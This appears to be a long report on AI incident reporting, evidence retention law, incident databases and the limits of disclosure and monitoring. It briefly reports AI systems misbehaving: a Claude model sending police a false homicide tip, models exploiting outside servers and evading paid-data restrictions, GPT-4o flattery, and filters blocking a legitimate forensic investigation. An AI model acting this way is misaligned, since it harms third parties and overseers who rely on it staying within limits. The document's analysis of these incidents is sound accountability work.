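On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The disclosure was part of a report on unintended model actions, which also covers Claude models that exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest summary. Anthropic published the model's message and the instructions that limited what it could do. They told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive,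 but didn't rule out filling in forms.

Those two facts let a reader question whether this was a control incident, which requires an agent to breach its operator's limits. No rule mentioned forms. One could argue that a false murder tip is destructive, or that the limits were badly drafted. If the company had reported only that the model "acted outside its instructions", that wording would have settled the question in the company's favour.

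To contain the problem, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The condition for restoring access is clear, but nobody outside the company can tell when it has been met.

### Four dates for each incident

The delays below are measured from the start of the event. "Unknown" means that neither the company's public account nor the reporting on it gives a date.

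| Incident | Event | Detection by the company responsible | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 25 April 2025 | By 27 April (2 days) | 27 April (2 days) | 27 April (2 days) |
| Claude's three faults | From 5 August 2025 | Late August (about 3 weeks) | By 9 September (about 5 weeks) | By 9 September (about 5 weeks) |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | Alert 19 July (8 days); link found 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face 16 July (5 days); OpenAI 21 July (10 days) |
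| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August (at most 54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days), by the government |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown; weeks before disclosure, according to staff | Unknown | Early September 2026, by Reuters |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | At least one in June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July 2026 |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | Unknown | About two months later, according to police | 9 October 2026 (83 days) |

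Companies report incidents in consumer products after short delays because users notice them. Millions of people were using ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not have kept the chatbot's flattery secret. An agent that enters someone else's system during an internal test may leave traces that only its developer can interpret. Reports of these incidents have long delays and missing dates.

Delays in detection and notice also need different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach among billions of runs, and better monitoring could shorten that time. It then took at least 29 more days to send an email, a delay that no monitoring tool would have reduced.

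### How the reports score

The ratings below show how well four reports cover the seven parts of an incident record. They are rough judgments based only on what the companies published, and the internal files may be better.

| Part of the record | OpenAI on GPT-4o | Anthropic on Claude's faults | Hugging Face on the breach | OpenAI on the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event facts | Partial: dates and behaviour, uncertain cause | Good: dates, models, share of requests | Good for its own systems; attacker unknown | Good: timed events from April to July |
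| Decision log | Good on the launch, no names | Partial | Partial: explains its choice of AI tool for reading the logs | Partial: gives the advice of 27 June without reasons |
| Communications | Partial | Good: dated public notices | Partial: mentions law enforcement, no times | Partial: dates of contact, no messages |
| Containment | Good | Good | Partial: steps without times | Good |
| Recovery | Partial: restored the old version | Partial | Partial: rebuilt machines and checked its software | Partial: conditions for some restarts, no approvers |
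| Escalation | Little | Little | Little | Partial: admits that leaders lacked key facts |
| Corrective action | Partial: promises without deadlines | Partial: promises without deadlines | Partial: fixes made, no test results | Partial: long plan, no deadlines for the changes to incident response |
| Who else had evidence | Users, for a few days | Users, about their own conversations | OpenAI, as it turned out | Hugging Face, METR, the maker of the compromised software |

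The reports score best on event facts and containment, because engineers write them and describing a subtle fault and its repair does little harm to a company's reputation. They score worst on escalation, because covering it would require a company to publish when its managers learned of the problem. That kind of information badly damaged Cruise.

OpenAI seems to recognise the gap. It plans to set severity levels that trigger escalation, and to decide who may pause a test, notify victims and approve a restart. Publishing such promises does not guarantee that they will prevent repeats.

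### Fast lessons and selective disclosure

The main argument for voluntary reports is speed. Hugging Face published its report within days, before it knew who had attacked it, and included a warning that other companies could use at once. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open model on its own machines. The report advised other companies to have one ready before they need it, advice for which no regulator's form has a field.

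OpenAI found the damage on 5 July and told the maker of the compromised software about one weakness the next day, so that the maker could protect its other customers. Anthropic announced the results of its own search nine days after OpenAI's first statement. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its logs, though neither company has said so.

A company that reports voluntarily decides which incidents are worth reporting. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach after Hugging Face had, and confirmed the wiki after Reuters had reported on it. The Decoder notes that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Published post-mortems are therefore a poor basis for counting incidents or ranking companies by safety, since the most open company can look like the most dangerous.

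Companies' reassurances deserve the most caution. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. This statement was carefully hedged and may well have been true, but by 12 August the company had documented the Medicare breach, and for weeks it added nothing to the July statement. Admissions are more reliable because a company has little reason to invent them, so OpenAI is probably right that its own staff advised against stopping the test.

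According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. The Hugging Face case suggests that investigators should also be free to interview the people who received the early warnings and to read what those people wrote at the time.

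## Court cases and privacy rules on keeping and disclosing records

The notes that OpenAI's staff made when they received the early warnings would help an investigator prevent another breach, but they would be just as useful to a lawyer suing the company. Hoefer (2026) describes this conflict in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A candid report may show when a company discovered a failure, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want to prove.

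The same date can both help and hurt a company. Hoefer includes a date that much of the coverage of the false murder tip left out. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the Philadelphia police in early October. This suggests that the company didn't withhold the information for two months, but it also shows that its monitoring missed the tip for that long.

A company might decide that it is safer to keep less. Tesla's experience in a Florida court suggests otherwise.

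### The crash data that Tesla couldn't find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending to look for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

When Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, they wanted the "collision snapshot", the data showing what the car's cameras had detected. Tesla said it didn't have this data. Thadani and Siddiqui trace what happened to it in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

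| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moments after the crash | The car uploads the snapshot to Tesla, receives a confirmation and marks its own copy for deletion |
| Unknown | Someone at Tesla probably deletes the central copy, according to testimony from an Autopilot engineer |
| About two months later | A police investigator takes the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician says the data is corrupted |
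| 2024 | The plaintiffs recover the computers from the police; Tesla suggests switching one on, but the plaintiffs' technical expert objects that this could destroy the data |
| October 2024 | The expert, a self-described hacker, finds the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents, along with proof that Tesla had received it |

Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but made the company pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

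The snapshot showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, those distances correspond to 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee. Tesla, which had gone years without the data, called it "amazingly helpful" and argued that it proved an attentive driver would have had time to react.

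In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably significantly affected the verdict. That is plausible, but the jury also heard three weeks of evidence about Autopilot itself, so nobody can say how much of the award was due to the missing data.

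In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

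An incident record could have prevented much of this dispute if it had listed the upload, the location of each copy, and the name of anyone who deleted one. The car's computers also needed a warning not to switch them on before copying their contents.

### Legal holds and lost electronic evidence

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may be needed in a legal case. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable, which can be months before anyone sues. For example, if a customer phones a pharmacy in March about a night in hospital, the pharmacy would find it hard to argue in September that it hadn't foreseen a lawsuit. It should issue the hold on the morning of her call.

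The legal hold has to reach the engineers who control automatic deletion as well as the managers who wrote the messages, because an email telling everyone to keep relevant documents won't stop a program that deletes conversations every night. The incident record should show when each of them received the hold and what they did.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a court can do when electronic evidence is lost. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, the rule applies only if the company had a duty to keep the information and lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. The penalty depends on the harm to the other side and on the company's intent.

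| What the court finds | What it can do under the rule |
|---|---|
| No harm to the other side's case and no intent to deprive it of the evidence | Nothing |
| Harm to the other side's case | Take measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss or barring the company from using certain evidence |
| Intent to deprive the other side of the evidence | Presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the company |

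Reasonable steps don't have to be perfect, and courts take a company's resources and legal experience into account, but they are less tolerant of excuses. Shortly before the rule took effect, a supermarket that had lost the video of a customer's fall argued that employees don't always follow policies. The judge called this a "cavalier disregard" of the supermarket's duties.

A company can also be responsible for evidence that another firm holds. According to *Judicature*'s article, a contractual right to obtain evidence can count as control over it, and courts have penalised a party that lost data because it stopped paying its storage provider. If the pharmacy's contract entitles it to the developer's logs, it should obtain them before they expire.

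Rule 37(e) doesn't cover physical objects, and the rules that do can be harsher. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against General Motors because the plaintiff, perhaps only through negligence, had let the car be destroyed before GM could examine it. A company that makes robots should therefore keep a damaged robot as well as its logs.

Rule 37(e) is deliberately lenient towards carelessness. According to the drafting committee's note, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, fear of severe penalties had led companies to spend too much on preserving data. An awkward effect of this leniency is that a company is harder to accuse of intent if it never looks closely at its deletion settings, although it still loses any data that would have helped its defence.

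### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Missing evidence will cost companies more in the EU under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was at fault.

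Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over raw logs may not be enough.

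If the company fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. Unlike the most severe US penalties, the presumption doesn't require proof of intent.

Logging nothing may not be a company's safest course, even though the directive sets no retention period for logs and a company can't disclose what it never had. Article 10 has a second presumption for cases where a claimant faces excessive difficulty, for example because the technology is complex, and can show that a defect or its link to the damage is likely. A company without logs would have little evidence to rebut either presumption.

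Suppose the pharmacy offers the chatbot under its own name and a court treats the pharmacy as the manufacturer. The incident record proves that the chatbot recommended twice the dose, so it would not win the pharmacy's case. But it would limit the case to the 12 customers who received that answer and help the pharmacy and the model's developer settle how much each should pay.

The decision log is less dangerous in such a case than managers may fear. Because the claimant doesn't have to prove fault, what the manager knew at 08:40 hardly affects liability. In a US case, where a jury may award punitive damages for especially bad conduct, that knowledge could matter a great deal. A company operating in both places can't keep two accounts of the same events, so its log has to be good enough for the American case.

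### Why Capital One had to disclose its breach report

US law lets parties to a lawsuit withhold some documents from their opponents. Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit, although an opponent with a substantial need for its factual content can sometimes obtain it. Neither protects the underlying facts. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that a client can't refuse to reveal a fact just because it told its lawyer about it.

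Capital One, a US bank, tried to use this protection after a 2019 breach exposed the data of about 106 million people. The bank already had an incident response contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed a further agreement under which Mandiant did the same kind of work but reported to the lawyers. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, Capital One said the report was work product.

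In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. The judges concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report without a lawsuit. The services hadn't changed when the lawyers became involved. Capital One had first paid for them as a business expense, not a legal one, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

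After a data breach at Target, a US retailer, one team investigated for ordinary business reasons while a separate team helped Target's lawyers prepare for litigation. In 2015, the court let Target withhold most of the second team's work, partly because the plaintiffs could get the facts from the first team.

The practice of separating the factual record from legal advice follows from these cases. A company needs to know what failed in order to repair its product and report to regulators, so it would write most of an incident record whether or not anyone sued. Courts are therefore unlikely to protect that material from disclosure. The company should write the record assuming that a claimant will read it, and keep legal advice in a separate file.

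| Factual record | Legal file |
|---|---|
| Twelve customers received a double dose from the chatbot | The lawyer's view of whether the pharmacy was negligent |
| The manager left part of the chatbot on until 11:30, and why | Advice on how to defend that decision in court |
| The pharmacy decided to send a report, with the date and the facts it relied on | Advice on whether the law required one |

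The decision log can record that the manager consulted a lawyer before deciding. It shouldn't include the advice, because disclosing the log might then disclose the advice.

A worse response to the Capital One ruling is to tell investigators to give their findings by phone and write nothing down. This leaves less for a claimant to read, but also less for the engineers who have to fix the product.

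### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The best-known dispute over keeping AI logs is the copyright case that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The Times and other publishers want to use ChatGPT's conversations to show how often the chatbot reproduces their articles. OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations, often because users had asked it to.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could set the deleted conversations aside or make them anonymous. Four months later, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May then required the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether because of a user's request or a privacy law.

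The order was broad enough to cover people whose conversations had nothing to do with newspapers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) calls it an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users. However, the court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI had no logs to keep for business customers whose contracts forbid it to store their prompts and answers.

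The two sides negotiated an end to the order, which the court approved on 9 October 2025. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan set out the terms in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended as of 26 September. The company still had to retain the logs already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep preserving data from certain accounts. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the retained logs.

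In January 2026, a district judge upheld Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's orders that OpenAI give the publishers suing it 20 million conversations with users' identities removed. He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

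The publishers in the case have since asked for sanctions, partly under Rule 37(e) (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and went on deleting some after the May order. They also say that its continuing deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, and the allegations remain unproven. According to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey’s, 2026), the company says that the publishers have mischaracterised events and are complaining about routine practices.

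Whoever is right, OpenAI would have been in a stronger position in January 2025 if it could have offered the judge a narrower option than keeping everything. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, and to keep figures on what each hold costs. A company with both can give a specific answer if a judge asks for an alternative.

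### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Microsoft observes in its advice on responding to AI incidents that AI systems often log little, keep records only briefly and anonymise inputs by default, and that these privacy defaults "narrow the forensic record". It recommends reconciling privacy with the needs of an investigation before an incident occurs, since a conversation that the system never saved cannot be recovered later.

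In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. There are two exceptions for legal claims. A company can refuse to erase data it needs for a claim, and a person can ask a company to keep data that the person needs for a claim, even if the company no longer needs it. The customer could therefore ask the pharmacy to keep her conversation until her lawyer had seen it. Neither exception would justify keeping every customer's health questions for years in case a customer sues.

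Redaction, which removes names and other private details, lets a company keep or share a conversation with less risk to the user, but it can also remove evidence. OpenAI's first version of the 20 million conversations contained 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable". According to News Plaintiffs, the later version still hid some of their own names and web domains, which they needed to search for.

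The pharmacy should hide the customer's name and address in working copies and keep the original under restricted access. The working copies should still show the medicine, the strength and the answer, because a tool that removes all medical details would remove the dose. Even then, an unusual combination of illnesses might identify someone, so redacted health conversations still need protection.

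A company can also keep every conversation in full for a short time and then delete it. This works when someone notices the problem quickly, as the pharmacy's customer did. A 30-day limit would be too short for incidents like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to find, or the false murder tip, which Anthropic took more than two months to find. A company should base the limit on how long its past incidents took to surface, and shorten it if detection improves.

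Targeted holds protect privacy best because they extend storage only for data connected with a known incident. But they can be too narrow. If the pharmacy had kept only the conversation the customer complained about, it would have lost the eight others that pointed to a second cause.

The three methods work best together. The pharmacy could store full conversations for 90 days and, as soon as staff open an incident record, place a hold on every conversation that might involve the same fault. It could keep the leaflets, system prompts and version history for years, because they usually contain no personal data. The 90-day period is a judgment, not a legal standard, and the pharmacy must keep conversations longer where the law sets a longer minimum.

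### Protecting people who report

Some industries encourage candid reports by limiting how others can use them. In US aviation, pilots and other staff can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme doesn't protect people who report accidents or crimes.

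A 2005 patient safety law gives US hospitals a different kind of protection. If a hospital prepares an analysis of its errors for a recognised patient safety organisation, that analysis is confidential and mostly unavailable to people suing the hospital. The law doesn't protect medical records or other original documents, so an injured patient can still obtain the chart and pay an expert to read it.

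Applying the hospital rule to AI products would leave the people they injure worse off than hospital patients. An outside expert can learn little from a chatbot's answer without the retrieved text and version history, which only the companies have, whereas a doctor can learn a lot from a patient's chart. Any protection for AI companies should therefore leave logs, versions, times and decisions available to claimants, and cover only analysis or reports that the company would not otherwise have produced.

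Hoefer notes that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. A near miss can also become evidence later, so the lack of a victim at the time is a weak reason to give its records extra protection from disclosure. If a pharmacist caught a double dose at the counter in February, a customer who went to hospital in March would want to prove that the pharmacy had been warned. A fair rule would protect the February report to a regulator but let her obtain the pharmacist's original message to the manager.

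Aviation's waiver also mainly protects individuals who admit their own mistakes. An AI company has more to gain from immunity than a pilot does, and more control over what it admits. Protecting employees who report a problem, inside the company or to a regulator, is less likely to shield a careless business. Protection for the company should depend on its preserving the evidence and telling the people affected, and shouldn't cover a misleading report like the one that led to Cruise's prosecution.

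Companies already have some protection for repairs. In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, though courts may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible. The pharmacy can therefore add its dosage check without the change counting as an admission of guilt. Many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation behind the repair, and a wider safe harbour would make the most difference there. Nobody yet knows whether it would make AI companies more candid, so GovAI's proposal to try such protections for a limited period is a reasonable way to find out.

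## Studies of incident databases and company disclosures

Most of an incident record never leaves the company, regardless of its legal protection. Researchers who study AI failures in general have to rely on the information that gets out, mainly through news stories, investor filings and reports to regulators. Several studies have measured how much is missing from these sources.

### Databases built from the news

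The AI Incident Database held almost 1,700 incidents by September 2026. Anyone can submit a case, and Sidhu and colleagues note that a leaderboard encourages people to submit more. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects reports of harm from reputable news media. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes the OECD's tracker as mostly automated and says that it was adding about 330 incident reports a month when the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total. The two projects search differently and may count differently, so neither project's count measures how often AI products fail.

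The five cases at the top of the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026 came from four news stories and a prosecutor's press release. Four of the cases are about people who used a tool to do harm, such as police officers who tracked women with licence-plate readers. The fifth is about a faulty output from an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments. It reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. One of the police cases relies on a television station's story from October 2022, so counting incidents by the date they entered the database would place it almost four years too late.

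A story like the one about the scribe starts with a patient who noticed the error and was willing to talk about it. The table shows how much of an incident record a journalist could normally obtain.

| Part of the record | What a news story can supply | What usually stays with the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Event facts | The patient's account and the false sentence | The recording, the model version, the settings, and whether other patients' notes had similar errors |
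| Decision log | A spokesperson's explanation afterwards | What staff knew at the time and which options they rejected |
| Communications | Public statements | Internal alerts, drafts and messages between the clinic and the developer |
| Containment and recovery | Whether the clinic stopped using the scribe | The exact times, and the tests before anyone switched it back on |
| Escalation | Usually nothing | When managers learned of the error |
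| Corrective action | A promise | Evidence that the change works |

The information in the right-hand column can become public through a court, an investigator or a leak, as happened with Cruise. Otherwise, more news coverage won't supply it. A news-based database also can't include a near miss that only the company's staff saw.

These collections are most useful for finding recurring problems. Before launching its chatbot, a pharmacy could search them for other chatbots that gave wrong doses and test for the same mistakes. They are less useful for comparing causes. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to every incident, and that reasonable people can classify the same case differently. There is also no agreed rule for whether to count a fault that affects forty customers as one incident or forty.

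Companies could fill some of the gaps in incident records themselves, but few seem to. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethics incidents by cause, responsible party and source of disclosure, and concludes that the developers and users of AI systems report too little. The research organisation MITRE runs a site where companies can report attacks on their AI systems in confidence. Confidentiality may bring in better evidence, but it also means that outsiders will see less of it.

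### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must regularly file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether publicly known AI incidents appear in those filings. They began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 to 21 listed US companies. The rest involved private or foreign companies, individuals, or organisations they couldn't identify with confidence. For each of the 307, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and event-driven reports from the following 12 months.

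| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

In 194 of the 278 cases, even the general language matched only the technology or only the harm. For example, a company might warn investors about errors in generative AI without mentioning that they could injure someone.

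Of the four disclosed incidents, two involved General Motors, one involved Meta, and one involved the property company Zillow. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. One of the General Motors disclosures came with a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise. Companies seem to tell investors about incidents that cost a lot of money or lead to legal proceedings, although seven cases are too few to establish this. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared in the filings, even as a lawsuit. Investors would therefore probably never read about a listed pharmacy's chatbot giving 12 customers a double dose.

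The counts are approximate. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the table's second row, and after review Chincholikar and Chawla moved one of them, a General Motors case, to the first row. To check for missed disclosures, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the other 300 incidents and found none. The miss rate could still be about 7%, which would mean about 20 more disclosures, but even then companies would have disclosed fewer than one in ten incidents.

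The finding doesn't show that any company broke the law. Filings have to cover what matters to investors, and many of the incidents were probably too small to affect a company the size of Alphabet, which accounts for 86 of the 307 incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla also left out press releases, company websites and earnings calls. Their sample contains only incidents that were already public, so it provides no evidence about how companies treat failures that aren't public.

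*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyses more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies and finds that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. The most common topics were legal and competitive risks, and many of the statements were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk. An insurer or customer therefore can't learn from the risk section of an annual report whether a company has had AI incidents, and would need to ask for its incident records.

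### Reports on medical devices that use AI

The FDA's public database, MAUDE, should be a better source than the news because medical device makers have to send the agency reports on individual events, but the reports on AI devices are often incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined all 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be linked to 823 AI devices. It found that basic facts were often missing, and more often than in reports on other devices.

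| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% is doubtful, because Babic and colleagues' counts for that field (610 of 943) come to 65%. Either figure is well above the one for devices generally. Missing context matters more for AI because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients. Some gaps also can't be filled later. In one case, the maker of a blood glucose monitor wrote that the user had refused to help it investigate.

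Completed fields can also be misleading. The database classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Two of the 943 reports were deaths, but neither written description suggested that the device was responsible. A third report, classified as an injury, involved a patient who had serious chest pain after a heart analysis wrongly cleared them. The manufacturer traced that error to a human analyst, not the software. Anyone who counted the categories without reading the descriptions would attribute all three events to the devices.

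It is also hard to say when an AI system's wrong output is a malfunction. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but no report about a single patient could show it. The form has no place for a fault visible only across a group. If doctors stop using an unhelpful tool, nobody has a reason to file a report.

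The pharmacy's chatbot is an easier case, because a double dose is wrong every time. Even so, staff found the second cause only when they compared all 20 conversations. A company that files a report on one customer should therefore add the results for everyone else who was exposed, using the free-text description if the form has no field for them.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a device is. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and the glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues note that their makers may just be unusually diligent about reporting, and that some of the glucose reports describe users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. The database doesn't record how often people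 use each device, so nobody can convert these counts into rates.

A lack of reports doesn't prove that a device is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared up to July 2023 and finds adverse-event reports for only 5.2% of them. The rest may be safe, or their errors may have gone unnoticed. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. For 22 of those 43, they found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. They searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some reports.

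Ren and colleagues also found that manufacturers recalled nine of the 18 devices with a report coded as having insufficient information, compared with 34 of the other 885. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the devices with such reports had about three times the hazard of recall, though the plausible range runs from slightly below one to almost 13 times. They suggest that vague reports may hide serious malfunctions. However, the study appears to record only whether a device ever had such a report, so some may have arrived after the recall, when users were looking for problems. The result is a reason to follow up vague reports quickly, but it doesn't show that better reports would have prevented recalls.

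Even finding the relevant reports takes a lot of work. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search across several regulators' databases, each with its own terms and search tools. The standard device names have no codes for AI, so the researchers had to screen reports by hand. Automated text analysis wasn't accurate enough to replace manual screening. A manufacturer can make this easier by stating in the description that the device uses AI and which software version was running.

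Despite their gaps, the reports reveal kinds of failure that deserve a closer look. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found reports on dozens of AI devices, including a heart monitor that allegedly missed abnormal heartbeats and an ultrasound device that allegedly misidentified fetal body parts. The FDA has now authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, twice as many as by the end of 2022, so the number of reports could rise even if each device becomes safer. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of evidence on AI in healthcare, likewise concludes that such reports show AI systems can be involved in real harm but don't give a reliable estimate of how often.

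### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA publishes data from the crash reports that companies send it under its standing general order. A report gives the vehicle's make and model, the time and place, the road and weather conditions, the vehicle's speed before the crash, what it hit, and the worst known injury. The reports are therefore much better than typical news stories for comparing the circumstances of many crashes.

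Some of the most useful fields can be blank in the public version. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of the crash, the driving software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended, as confidential business information. Without the written account, a reader may know that a car hit a cyclist at 12 mph but not which of them turned into the other's path. Without the software version, nobody outside the company can check whether crashes increased after an update.

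The reports also omit the total mileage of a company's fleet. Suppose one robotaxi company has 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million. The second has half as many crashes but five times the crash rate (10 per million miles instead of 2). A fair comparison also requires the same definition of a crash and similar roads, because a fleet in city traffic will have more minor collisions than one on empty highways.

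For driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, the number of reported crashes depends partly on what the manufacturer can detect. A crash is more likely to be reported if the car automatically sends crash data to its maker, because the maker of an unconnected car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A manufacturer with good data can therefore look worse than a competitor that doesn't know about its own cars' crashes. More than one company can also report the same crash.

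### What automatic monitors miss

All of these sources depend on somebody noticing the incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automatic monitoring at AI providers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs while the system is running, and slower, more thorough classifiers examine anything suspicious. If the logs still exist, periodic reviews search them for problems that the filters can't detect.

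Such descriptions cover what companies have set up, but not how much it catches. The best measurement is in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which uses Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

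| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate an incident (in units that conceal the real times) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

For generative AI, a smaller share of people's reports than of monitors' alerts turned out to be false alarms. Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute the monitors' weakness partly to the services being new, with almost half still in development or preview. Many of the monitors had also been adapted from ones built for other kinds of software. Monitors can detect an unresponsive server much more easily than a fluent but wrong answer.

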